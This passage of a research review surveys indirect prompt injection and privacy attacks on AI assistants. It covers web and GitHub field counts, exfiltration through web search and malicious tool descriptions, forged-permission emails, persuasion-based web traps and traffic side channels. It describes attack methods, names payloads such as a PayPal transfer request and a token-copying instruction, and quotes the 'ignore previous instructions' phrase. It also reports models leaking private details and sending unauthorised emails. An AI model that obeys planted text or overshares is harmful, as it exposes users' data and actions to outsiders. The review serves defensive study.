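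The most common aim in Unit 42's data was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker intended, so a hidden line telling the AI to delete its database counts as critical even if no assistant that reads the page has a database.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* reports ten cases that the security company Forcepoint found by searching live sites for four phrases. One page gave the AI a PayPal link and instructions for sending $5,000. The same site is on Unit 42's list, so adding the two companies' cases together would count it twice.

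Sewani calls all the people who wrote these prompts attackers, but some of them look more like irritated or playful site owners. One blogger used hidden text to ask for credit, a mention of his consulting work, and the word "cows" repeated many times. Another site included instructions for the AI to refuse questions about its content and offer a poem about corn. A third prompt contained a request for a secret key and an instruction not to reveal "the flag". That is the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking competition, so the page may have been part of a puzzle.

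Sewani thinks the same wording on several sites points to organised tooling. People also copy jokes and protests from one another, so shared wording is weak evidence of organisation. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the Google and Forcepoint reports, notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

### How common planted instructions are

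None of these three reports estimates how much of the web contains planted instructions, but *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives a lower bound. The researchers and their colleague Giancarlo Pellegrino searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases, then grouped similar matches and checked them by hand. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

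Most of these instructions had little to do with theft, and the site's own operator had written about four-fifths of them. The researchers then added examples from two other search services, bringing the total to 15,387. The largest group, 8,894, was meant to disrupt the AI, typically by making it output random numbers or nonsense. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 were meant to expose AI visitors, for example by telling any AI filling in a form to include a particular word. Only 13 were meant to extract data, including 9 requests for the system's own instructions.

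Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained a planted instruction at that time, which suggests that much of the material is old text that nobody has removed. This does not contradict the 32% rise Google reported, which covers only malicious cases in a later period.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions by giving 13 models the pages that contained them, in four different formats, and asking for summaries. When the page was in plain text, small models followed the planted instruction in 8% of trials, and larger and commercial models did so in 2.4% to 3.4%. Models followed the instructions less often when the format showed that the text had been hidden from human readers, although some avoided the attack only because the page was too long for them to process. The models had no tools or private data, so these rates show how often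 summaries were spoiled and do not estimate the chance of a theft.

A successful attack could do more damage on GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Many projects there now have AI agents that read each new bug report or proposed change, and some of those agents hold passwords or can run commands. Anyone with an account can write a bug report. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), a newer count, covers 142.7 million reports, proposed changes and comments, including every public report and proposed change from June to September 2026.

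The researchers began with a keyword search like those used on the web, covering one month. After they removed automated output and text by project owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false alarms. They then searched for any text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to an agent, whatever its wording. Two language models sorted the results, and the researchers reviewed every remaining item by hand.

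This produced 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI. Two-thirds were notes that projects left for their own agents. Only 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, about one in 3.3 million items. The rate of hidden texts of all kinds more than doubled in four months, but notes between a project's own agents grew fivefold, so the overall increase does not show that attacks doubled.

The attacks were better aimed than most of those on the web. More than half targeted the agents that a project's maintainers use to sort reports, review code or run tests. One in five named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project. In July 2026, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report with the project behind Google's Gemini command-line program. A hidden section contained instructions for the agent that checks for duplicate reports to copy an access token to a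 place where a later step might publish it. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Removing the hidden comments before the model read the text stopped all the attacks.

| Source | Where it looked | How it found candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Common Crawl, several snapshots to February 2026 | Known phrases | Malicious cases up 32%, no total |
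| Unit 42 | Its own monitoring | Its own detection systems | Twelve cases, one scam advertisement and percentages, no total |
| Sewani | Live websites | Four phrases | Ten cases |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses, October 2025 | 3,963 phrases | 9,676 pages in Common Crawl |
| Nakibly and Babo | 142.7 million GitHub items, August 2025 to September 2026 | Hidden text of any wording | 2,281 texts, of which 43 were attacks |

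### Why attacks can be easy to demonstrate and rare in practice

Researchers have broken into one commercial assistant after another, yet the searches found few serious attempts at theft. One explanation is that planting instructions on the web does not pay well. An attacker's expected gain is roughly

N × p × q × v − c

where N is the number of assistants that read the planted text, p is the share that follow it, q is the share of those that hold something valuable and have a way to send it out, v is the value of each success and c is the cost of the attack. If 1,000 assistants read a page, 1% obey and 10% of those can make payments, the attacker gets one payment.

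Researchers face easier conditions than criminals. They choose an assistant that has private data and an exit channel, which makes q equal to 1, and they can rewrite the prompt until it works. Google describes the criminal's position similarly, saying that these attacks seemed exotic and difficult and that a compromised AI system often could not reliably carry out a harmful action. The companies behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons are more likely to find a suitable target because they need only an assistant with a memory. The ready-made code costs them almost nothing, so the practice can be worthwhile even if it seldom works. Attackers on GitHub also targeted agents likely to have something worth stealing.

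Poor detection could also make attacks look rarer than they are. EchoLeak and ReLeak reached Copilot through private email, which web archives do not contain. A hostile site can show its planted text only to AI visitors and give everyone else, including the archive, a harmless page. Searches for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" tend to find the clumsiest attempts, and would probably have missed the EchoLeak and ReLeak prompts, which read like routine business. The GitHub count did not depend on wording and still found few attacks, which suggests that hidden attacks are rare on GitHub at least. It did not cover instructions in plain view or messages in people's inboxes.

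Repairs reduce p, often before criminals learn of the method. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and the ReLeak flaws before the researchers published them, so attacks copied from the reports would have failed. This may be one reason Google saw so little reuse of published data-theft prompts. It cannot be the whole reason, because xAI had not repaired Grok when Adversa AI described its attack, and criminals can also look for new flaws.

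Finally, attackers have simpler methods. Someone who wants to read people's chats can publish an extension that copies every chat, without having to get past a model's training or a developer's filters. The two extensions that OX Security found reached about 900,000 installs, and the search of 1.2 billion web addresses and two other services found 13 prompts seeking data. These figures measure different things, but they are consistent with thieves preferring the simpler method.

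Extensions of this kind copy only what appears in the browser, whereas an assistant under an attacker's control could search a whole mailbox or file store for material the user has not opened in years. Planted instructions therefore become more attractive to attackers as people connect more accounts to their assistants. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication because more capable AI systems are more valuable targets and attackers are using AI agents to lower their costs.

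## Laboratory tests of extracting private context

In a laboratory, researchers can run an attack hundreds of times on an assistant whose secrets they wrote themselves and count how often it reveals them. The resulting percentages depend heavily on how the researchers set up the test.

### How researchers build a test

In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) have an assistant answer an insurer's questions on behalf of a fictional hospital so that the insurer can approve a patient's claim. They give the assistant a synthetic profile of the patient, with diagnoses, prescriptions and family history, and a rule that labels each item as appropriate or inappropriate to share. The labels apply contextual integrity. For example, the insurer may need the diagnosis behind the claim but not the family's history of cancer.

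A second language model plays the insurer and tries to extract a given fact without access to the profile. A third model, given the correct answer, reads the conversation after each exchange and judges whether the fact has leaked. The attack success rate is the share of conversations with a leak.

The researchers ran each attack on 20 patients, so a single patient moves the rate by five percentage points. When they ran the test with an honest insurer, the assistant finished its task in two to five exchanges and leaked nothing, so the leaks in the main test came from the attacker's questions, not from a general tendency to leak.

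### Counting what an attacker can infer

In one conversation, the assistant mentioned the patient's prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant, and the attacker worked out that the patient had depression. The assistant never stated the diagnosis, so a scorer that counted only verbatim disclosure would have recorded no leak.

If an assistant names the diagnosis in three out of ten conversations and mentions only the drug in another two, the disclosure rate is 30% when only verbatim disclosures count. It rises to 50% if the count includes the two conversations where the attacker can infer the diagnosis from the drug.

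Das and colleagues scored inferences by having the attacker guess the diagnosis 20 times, each time from a different sample of the conversation. With the threshold at 90%, they counted a leak if the same answer came up at least 18 times and matched the profile. By this measure, one version of the attacker learned the patient's mental health condition in 70% of conversations.

The attacker's confident guesses were also sometimes wrong. It tried to diagnose even patients with no mental health condition, because it read too much into general talk about depression or anxiety. The scorer could discard these guesses because it knew the profile, but a real attacker could not tell them from the correct ones. The 70% therefore measures how often the conversation revealed the secret, and overstates how far an attacker could trust the answer.

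### Sending data out through web search

In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built an agent that could search a company's internal documents and fetch web pages, which meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. The documents held a secret about a fictional "Project Alpha". A user asked the agent to summarise a blog post, and the post contained hidden instructions to look up the secret and include it in the address of another web request. The attack succeeded if the secret reached the researchers' server, so scoring it required no judge.

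The researchers wrote the planted text in 89 ways and made 12 versions of each, including the unaltered one. This gave 1,068 attacks, which they tried once each on 28 models in October 2025. Some of the results were:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Mercury | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 nano and four others | 0% |

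Larger models were not consistently more or less likely to leak. In the Hermes 4 family, the version with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) leaked in 6.0% of attacks, and the version with 405 billion leaked in 0.1%. Rall and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how developers train them, and point to OpenAI's practice of teaching models to rank their sources. That would explain the low leak rates of OpenAI's models, but the experiment did not vary the training, so it cannot confirm this.

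Disguising the text, for example by encoding it or replacing words with emoji, usually made the attack less successful because the model had more trouble following the instructions. The test also had no filters, which such disguises are meant to get past.

A zero in the table means only that the texts in this collection failed. Several of the most effective ones came from role-playing tricks that had been public since 2023, so developers had had time to train against them. A model that resists these old tricks might still follow businesslike emails such as those in EchoLeak and ReLeak. But the test also made the attack easier, because the researchers sent the agent straight to the hostile page, whereas a criminal would have to get that page into the search results.

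### A malicious tool that receives the context

An attacker who supplies a tool can try to get the assistant to hand over its context directly. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three conditions for this theft: the assistant must choose the malicious tool, it must pass its context to the tool as input, and the tool's code must send that input to the attacker.

Malicious code in a tool cannot do this alone because the tool is a separate program. When a model calls a tool, it writes the tool's name and arguments (the values the tool needs), and the application passes only those arguments to the tool. A weather tool, for example, might receive a city and a date. Its code could copy these to an attacker, and if it had permission to read the user's files, it might also find saved memories or documents. But it receives only the parts of the current request and conversation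 that the model writes into the arguments.

The attacker therefore has to influence the model, and can do this through the tool's name and description. Jia and colleagues trained a small language model to write these. During training, the small model received no reward if the agent ignored the tool, and a larger reward the more closely the arguments the agent passed to it matched the context. The finished descriptions presented the context as something the tool needed to work correctly, without openly telling the agent to hand it over.

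The researchers measured the match between the arguments A and the true context C by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits(A, C) / max(|A|, |C|)

The researchers tested the descriptions on 200 simulated users not used in training. When the target was the user's current request, the agent chose the malicious tool in 92% of cases and passed on the request with a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means an exact copy. For the conversation history, the figures were 89% and 0.85. The agent also revealed which other tools the user had installed, though less completely.

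The similarity score counts only cases in which the agent chose the tool. An older attack tested for comparison scored 0.84 for the user's request, close to ContextLeak's score, but the agent chose its tool in only 14% of cases. Multiplying the similarity score by the share of cases in which the agent chose the tool gives a fairer comparison, with about 0.12 for the older attack and 0.91 for ContextLeak.

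These results come from an agent running Qwen3 8B, a small open model that the researchers had also used during training. The descriptions also worked on models the researchers had not used in training. The agent chose the malicious tool in 71% of cases with GPT-5.1 and 60% with GPT-4.1. In a separate test on a commercial product, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent chose it in 22 of 100 cases, with a similarity of 0.77.

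Differences in the tests could explain part of the threefold gap between the results for Claude and GPT-5.1. Claude Code had 20 tools to choose from, while the users in the training set had three to five besides the malicious one, and the researchers found that the attack on the tool list weakened as they added harmless tools. They had also trained the descriptions for Claude Code against a different model.

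All these figures assume that the user has already installed the tool. The researchers also assumed the third condition, because earlier work had shown that a tool's code can send out whatever it receives. They tried four detection programs that could check a tool before installation, but these missed at least 97% of the malicious descriptions. The programs looked for suspicious commands, and the descriptions read like ordinary documentation.

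### Drawing out a fact in conversation

The insurer in the hospital test can only ask questions, which it adapts to the assistant's answers. In a conversation that Das and colleagues published, it first asks about lifestyle and family risks. It then claims that new guidelines sometimes require insurers to ask about hereditary markers, and the assistant reveals an early fatal heart attack on the mother's side of the family.

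The researchers tried one attacker that planned a series of smaller goals and another that chose each question based on the last answer. The first obtained the family history from 65% of the patients, and the second from 75%. People who checked the conversations found that the scoring model had missed one leak for each attacker, so the corrected figures were 70% and 80%.

In another scenario, the assistant used a candidate's calendar to arrange a job interview. The two attackers uncovered the candidate's other job interviews in 55% of conversations. Two attacks from earlier research uncovered none, so a developer who tested only with those attacks would have thought the assistant was safe.

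A more capable attacker did better against the same assistant. The planning attacker succeeded with 55% of patients when it ran on a model with 8 billion parameters, 65% with 32 billion and 90% with 70 billion. The assistant ran on a 32-billion-parameter model throughout. If this holds for larger models, an unchanged assistant that passes a test today could fail it later, because attackers will have better models.

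The ConVerse benchmark (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tests a harder case, in which the assistant has to reveal something. The assistant plans a trip, a home purchase or an insurance package by negotiating with the service provider's agent, which needs some personal details to make a suitable offer. The benchmark has 12 invented users and 864 attacks, of which 611 seek private information and 253 try to divert the assistant's actions or choices.

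Each request comes with a plausible reason. In one example, the provider's agent asks about house guests so it can recommend a suitable home. The user's files mention that "Lisa's parents visit monthly from Vancouver". The assistant is allowed to say that the user needs room for visiting family, but it leaks private information if it says who visits, how often or from where.

Claude Sonnet 4 was poor at this kind of summarising. In the insurance tests, it leaked in 94% of attacks on information that the provider needed only in general terms, 83% of attacks on related information that the provider did not need, and 58% of attacks on information unrelated to insurance.

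In the travel tests, which covered all seven models, the leak rate ranged from 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 89% for GPT-5. Gomaa and colleagues see a conflict between usefulness and privacy, with more capable models leaking more. Their results only partly support this. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 3.5 leaked least and also produced the least suitable or least complete plans. But Claude Sonnet 4 completed 95% of the required parts of a plan and GPT-5 completed 97%, with options of about the same quality. Since Claude Sonnet 4 leaked in only 56% of attacks, GPT-5 gave away much more than the task required.

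The scoring in ConVerse is narrower than in the hospital test. The judge, GPT-5 itself, checked whether particular passages from the user's files appeared in the assistant's messages. It would probably have missed a case like the sertraline prescription, where the assistant reveals a fact without stating it.

### Inferring topics from encrypted replies

Someone who watches network traffic needs no access to the model, the assistant or anything it reads. Encryption hides the words but not the amount of data:

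size of encrypted message = size of original message + constant

Most assistants display a reply while the model is still generating it, so the service sends the text in small pieces. In early 2024, many services sent one token at a time, and the size of each encrypted piece revealed the token's length. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used these lengths to reconstruct replies from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot.

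Many different texts fit the same sequence of lengths. A sentence missing only a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun can be completed grammatically in about 800,000 ways. Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to turn a sequence of lengths into likely text. To narrow the possibilities, they trained it on the assistant's usual phrasing and gave it the sentence it had just reconstructed. They accurately reconstructed 29% of the replies and identified the topic of 55%. Cloudflare, which runs AI services for other companies, responded by adding a random amount of filler to each piece.

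Knowing the topic of a conversation would be enough for many surveillance agencies. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could pick out conversations about the legality of money laundering. They sent 100 phrasings of the question to 28 models, 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained software to recognise the topic from the size and timing of the encrypted data, and tested it on phrasings not used in training.

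Such software is useful only if it raises few false alarms, because the topic will be rare in real traffic. Suppose there are 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, is then

precision = r / (r + 10,000f)

where r is recall, the share of money-laundering conversations that the software catches, and f is the share of unrelated conversations that it flags by mistake. If the software catches 20% of the target conversations and wrongly flags just one unrelated conversation in a thousand, only about 2% of its alarms are correct.

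For 17 of the 28 models, McDonald and Bar Or project a precision of 100% at 20% recall, but their sample seems too small to support such an exact figure. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected precision falls from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. Putting 10.5% into the formula gives about one false alarm in 2,350 unrelated conversations, which is the rate a single false alarm would produce if the researchers tested the software on a fifth of their unrelated questions. A precision of 100% therefore probably means no false alarms in some 2,300 conversations, too few to rule out a rate at which false alarms would far outnumber real cases. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about the projection. The experiment does show that traffic from many services carried a strong signal of the topic.

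These measurements were made before OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft fixed their services between August and October 2025. Some other providers declined to act or did not reply. Random filler of the kind that OpenAI and Microsoft adopted made the attack less accurate but did not stop it, though McDonald and Bar Or think the attack is probably no longer practical against such filler with current methods.

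In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) were less reassuring about such defences. They examined seven common ways of deploying an assistant in October 2025 and found full protection in only one. Their attacker first uses the same application as an ordinary customer and records many conversations and the traffic they produce. To reconstruct a victim's conversation, the attacker finds the recorded conversations with the most similar traffic, and a language model uses them to draft a reply that fits the victim's traffic. A second model then infers what the user probably asked, and the process repeats with the improved guess.

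This attack recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation on medical and legal applications built on DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues also report an average success rate of 95%. That figure is higher because an attempt to recover a prompt or reply counts as a success if the result is at least 50% similar in meaning to the original. A reconstruction that names the right illness but the wrong medicine might pass. The choice of applications also made the attack easier, because an attacker who knows that an application gives medical diagnoses can rule out most subjects before looking at any traffic.

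### Why the rates cannot be ranked together

Leak rates can differ widely between versions of a model, and newer versions are not always safer. In the web-search test, Grok 3 mini leaked in 4.5% of attacks and Grok 4 in 72.4%. All the models in that test and in ConVerse date from 2025 or earlier, so later models may have different rates.

The number of attempts matters too. If an attack works with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

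1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, an attack that works 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. In the hospital test, an attacker that sent separate messages without learning from the replies obtained the family history from 15% of patients, even though it could send as many messages as the adaptive attacker.

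Attackers in these tests also differ in how much they know. The planted text in the web-search test named the project whose secret the attacker wanted. The requests in ConVerse came from people who had the users' files, so every question was about a fact that existed. The ContextLeak attacker knew which agent the victim used but nothing about the victim. When the researchers tested the tool on subjects and data unlike those in its training, the rate at which the agent chose it fell from 92% to 83% for the user's request and from 89% to 74% for the conversation history.

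The wording of the privacy rule can change the result even when the assistant obeys the rule. If the rule protects "mental health conditions" but allows prescriptions, an assistant can mention sertraline, an antidepressant, without breaking the rule. A rule against revealing anything that points to a mental health condition would cover the drug, but the assistant might then withhold a prescription that the insurer needs to approve the claim. In the house-guest example, the approved answer would count as a leak if the rule protected all information about the family.

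The term "success rate" has no fixed meaning. Cui, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *VORTEXPIA*, report a rate of 90.9% on one model for an attack that obtained no private data. The attack plants text containing invented personal details, presented as if the user had supplied them earlier, to make the assistant ask the user for the real ones. Language models then score each reply between 0 and 1, based on how many questions it asks, how sensitive they are and how likely a person is to answer. The success rate is the average score. No person took part, so the figure does not measure whether anyone would answer. The scores also differed between the scoring models. When Cui and colleagues tried the attack on a search application, one scoring model's average was 66% and the other's was 98%.

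| Test | What the attacker already has | What counts as success | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rall and colleagues | A hostile page that the agent opens | The secret reaches the attacker's server | 0% to 72.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | A malicious tool that the user has installed | The agent chooses the tool, with the copied text scored separately | 92% for the user's request in the main test, 22% on Claude Code |
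| Das and colleagues | A conversation with the assistant | The assistant states the fact, or the attacker infers it | 35% to 90% stated, 60% to 70% when inference also counts |
| Gomaa and colleagues | A negotiation with the assistant | Chosen passages appear in the assistant's messages | 28% to 89% in the travel tests |
| Cui and colleagues | Planted text that the assistant reads | Judges give a high score to the assistant's questions | Up to 90.9% |
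| McDonald and Bar Or | A view of the network traffic | The software recognises one topic | 100% precision at 20% recall for 17 of 28 models, projected |
| Zhang and colleagues | A view of the traffic and an account on the same application | The recovered text is at least half similar in meaning | 95% |

Two of these tests included Claude Sonnet 4. It leaked nothing in the 1,068 web-search attacks, which tested whether it would obey a stranger's commands in a web page. ConVerse's privacy attacks tested whether it would share too much with a company it was supposed to be talking to, and it leaked in 73% of them across all three subjects. Training a model to ignore instructions in tool results could eliminate the first kind of leak without reducing oversharing, because the provider's agent in ConVerse only has to ask a reasonable-sounding question.

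## Arguments and tests on persuading the assistant

A model that ignored every command in an email would still need to use the information in it, which could be false. Suppose an assistant that handles travel refunds reads an email saying that the department head has approved one. The assistant should pay if this is true, but an attacker who made up the approval could send an email with the same wording. Ignoring commands wouldn't stop this attack, because the email contains none.

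Google DeepMind's *AI Agent Traps* (2026), a classification of attacks on AI agents, separates planted commands from misleading framing. The invented approval is misleading framing, and it is also a persuasion attack because it gives the assistant a reason to act. Real attacks often mix commands and framing. For example, Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed it when it was framed as a "routine business requirement".

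Developers have mostly tried to make models separate instructions from data. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that this cannot work for assistants that deal with other people, because a legitimate approval and a forged one both arrive as data.

### The argument, premise by premise

Their argument borrows the five elements of contextual integrity and applies them to actions as well as disclosures. It runs as follows:

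1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on who is asking, who receives the result, whose interests it affects, what the action is, and who has permitted it. The form of the request does not settle the matter.
2. An outsider can give the assistant a false account of any of these, chosen so that the action would be appropriate if the account were true.
3. The assistant can check some claims before it acts, but not all of them.
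4. A genuine request and an attack can therefore look exactly alike to the assistant.
5. An assistant that receives the same information in two situations must act with the same probability in both.

Call that probability p. In the attack, the assistant makes a mistake if it acts, which happens with probability p. In the genuine case, it makes a mistake if it holds back, which happens with probability 1 − p. The two error rates always add up to one:

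p + (1 − p) = 1

So at least one of them is 50% or more. An assistant that always follows a fixed rule gets one of the two cases wrong every time.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian add that an attacker may not need to lie about permission. An email might ask the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. If that is true, confirming helps the user. But an attacker can make the same appeal to the user's interests, and the assistant has no evidence to distinguish the attacker's email from a genuine one.

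### What the argument rules out

The proof shows only that an assistant cannot be both perfectly safe and fully useful when a genuine request and an attack look identical. An assistant that never acts on a claim it cannot check has p = 0 and never falls for this kind of attack, but it also ignores the real approval from the department head.

The proof is very short and does not establish how common those situations are. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their frequency depends on what the assistant can verify and what the attacker controls. If the assistant can look up the refund in the department's records, the two cases no longer look alike and the result does not apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict that assistants working alone will increasingly encounter claims they cannot check.

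The assistant can also ask the user. This takes some of the user's time, but a delayed refund is a much smaller loss than a missed or fraudulent one. The dilemma is therefore hardest for an assistant that has nobody to ask.

Counting errors also hides how much they matter. Suppose a share q of the messages that look alike are attacks, acting on an attack costs L, and acting on a genuine message gains B. Acting is better on average when

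(1 − q)B > qL

If one message in a thousand is an attack, acting on the messages does more good than harm overall as long as an attack does less than 999 times as much harm as a genuine message does good. That might justify confirming a meeting automatically but not transferring someone's savings. The share of attacks can rise, because attackers will send more of the messages that work. Designs that limit what a deceived model can do make a similar trade-off by blocking the most damaging actions, regardless of the reason given in the message.

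All of this applies to people too. An employee who receives a perfectly forged approval faces the same choice, and a more intelligent employee would do no better without more information. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect assistants to be worse than people at spotting forgeries, and only tests can show whether they are.

### Forged permission

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user asked only for a summary, and the attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email. A second copy of the model wrote the attack emails. After each failure, a judge explained what had gone wrong and the attacker tried again. The attacker had up to three runs of 15 emails in each of 150 scenarios.

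The attack succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, while unrevised emails from an earlier set succeeded in 0.67%. Persistence explains only part of the difference, because the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases. The attacker's instructions recommended forging an earlier message from the user and quoting it below the new one.

In one scenario, a user called Michelle asked for a summary of messages about staff training. The original email said that a colleague had cleared her assistant to send confirmations, and the assistant warned her that she had not given it that permission. The attacker then added a forged reply from Michelle saying that her assistant dealt with routine acknowledgements. The assistant treated the permission as coming from her and offered to send the confirmation. A vaguer forgery was less effective because the assistant decided that an audit record needed her personal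 approval. The assistant sent the email after the third version, which mentioned training confirmations specifically and said that other departments had already replied.

The most successful emails also worked on other models without changes. They succeeded in 63.3% of cases with GPT-5.4, 89.3% with GPT-5.2 and 92.6% with Gemini 3 Pro.

These failures are serious, but unlike the error in the proof, they were avoidable. Michelle had asked for a summary, so the assistant could have sent nothing. An assistant with access to her sent mail could also have looked for the quoted message. The test made this caution less likely by instructing the assistant to send a reply without asking whenever it judged one appropriate. The stakes were also low, since many of the scenarios involved routine confirmations. The same model might be more careful with a payment.

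In a larger test, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other said, for example, that an automated reply would be fine. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails claiming permission and 49.8% of the others. The false claim added only about four percentage points, and most of the errors happened because the model was already too willing to send email.

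SecAlign, a version of Llama that Meta trained to resist planted instructions, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have covered only recognisable attack wording, or taught it never to act on outside content, which conflicted with this test's instructions. Two of Meta's detection programs could barely distinguish the versions, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The programs received only the emails, not the user's request, so they lacked the information needed to judge whether a reply was right or wrong.

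Two further tests had no attacker. They suggest that better information can reduce errors without making the assistant less useful. In one, the user let the assistant handle a certain kind of request from a colleague, who then asked for something else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these unauthorised requests when it had no record of earlier work with the colleague, and 7.0% when it had one. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. With the record, all the models still carried out at least 93% of permitted requests.

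The other test put a permitted task and an unauthorised message to an outsider in the same email thread. GPT-5.4 contacted the outsider in 34% of scenarios, and GPT-5.2 did so in 65%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and 12% for GPT-5.2, and the models still completed the permitted task almost every time. At the limit described in the proof, an assistant cannot become safer without becoming less useful, so these models were well short of that limit.

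### Arguments that claim no permission

To test argument alone, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian barred the attacker from inventing quotes, policies, earlier agreements or a manager's approval. The attacker could only argue that replying was right, for example because delay would harm the user, other people were waiting, or answering was a normal part of handling the email. The assistant's reply counted as a success only if it did something substantive, such as confirming a booking, rather than just saying "thanks".

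In one example, an email from conference organisers said that the user might lose a place on a panel unless someone confirmed it. The assistant summarised the email and left the decision to the user. Later versions said that the user was in meetings all day and that only the assistant was available to respond. Eventually the attacker wrote as if replying were an ordinary part of the assistant's role, and the assistant confirmed the place.

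These attacks reached a 79.0% success rate against GPT-5.2 but rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The assistant's instructions were to check with the user when unsure, so GPT-5.2 had a safe alternative that it often did not take. The gap between the two models makes it hard to attribute the failures to a limit shared by all assistants.

The 79.0% should be read with caution because the attacker sometimes broke its own rule and claimed that the user had agreed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian therefore treat this part of the study as qualitative. Even the attacks that obeyed the rule relied on claims that the assistant couldn't check, such as the risk of losing the place and the user's day of meetings. The rule barred the attacker from inventing permission, but not from inventing an emergency.

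### Principles of human persuasion on web pages

The psychologist Robert Cialdini describes seven principles that make people more likely to agree to a request. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether these principles also work on AI agents that use websites, in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. They built the test on copies of six sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn, and planted text where an outsider could write it, such as a profile or the location of a calendar event. The text urged the agent to click a button or link to another site, and one click counted as a successful attack.

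The benchmark combines the seven principles with five known methods of manipulating language models, such as supplying fake reasoning steps. Korgul and colleagues tried each of the 35 combinations on 18 tasks, for a total of 630 attacks per model. Across six models, an average of 25% succeeded, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Llama 4 Maverick clicked in only 17% of attacks, but this low rate may not reflect good judgement, because the model also completed only 22% of tasks when there was no attack.

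Korgul and colleagues report each principle's share of the 948 successes. Each principle had the same number of runs, 540, so it is possible to work out success rates:

| Principle | Kind of appeal | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof | Others have already done this | 172 | 32% |
| Consistency | This follows from what you have already done | 170 | 31% |
| Reciprocity | A favour deserves something in return | 134 | 25% |
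| Scarcity | The opportunity will soon be gone | 130 | 24% |
| Authority | Someone in charge requires this | 130 | 24% |
| Liking | The request comes from someone friendly | 113 | 21% |
| Unity | We belong to the same group | 99 | 18% |

This ranking does not show that persuasion made the attacks work, because every attack used one of the principles and there was no plain request for comparison. The differences may also come from the wording chosen for each principle. The authority text, for instance, included a claim that the agent could not see the page until it accepted some terms, which is close to a command.

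Telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions was the least effective of the five methods of manipulation. By the same calculation, it worked in about 15% of runs, while fake reasoning steps worked in about 30%.

The form of the request mattered more than the principle behind it. With the same task and 35 texts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked a planted button in 46% of cases and a planted link in 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 66% and 9%. This sevenfold difference suggests that the agents responded to the page's layout as well as to the argument, though a person might also find a button more natural to press.

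Position mattered too. Korgul and colleagues asked agents to find out from a copy of LinkedIn where a job candidate could legally work, and moved the planted text around the site:

| Position of the planted text | User named the "About" section | User named only the profile |
|---|---|---|
| A random post in the main feed | 1% | 4% |
| The candidate's own post | 7% | 9% |
| The "About" section of the profile | 59% | 52% |
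| The recommendations on the profile | 20% | 29% |

The attack worked best where the agent was looking for its answer. When the user pointed the agent to the "About" section, attacks there succeeded slightly more often and attacks elsewhere less often. An attacker who can guess the user's question can choose a good place for the text. These results combine three open models, so they may not hold for GPT-5 or Claude.

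Attacks also succeeded more often when their text matched the task. Korgul and colleagues changed up to a fifth of the wording in attacks on two tasks, for example by replacing "the content" with "the meeting details". Success rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food delivery task. They call these the most vulnerable tasks in the benchmark, which seems inconsistent with starting rates far below the average of 25%. The size of the increase is uncertain because they tested only two tasks.

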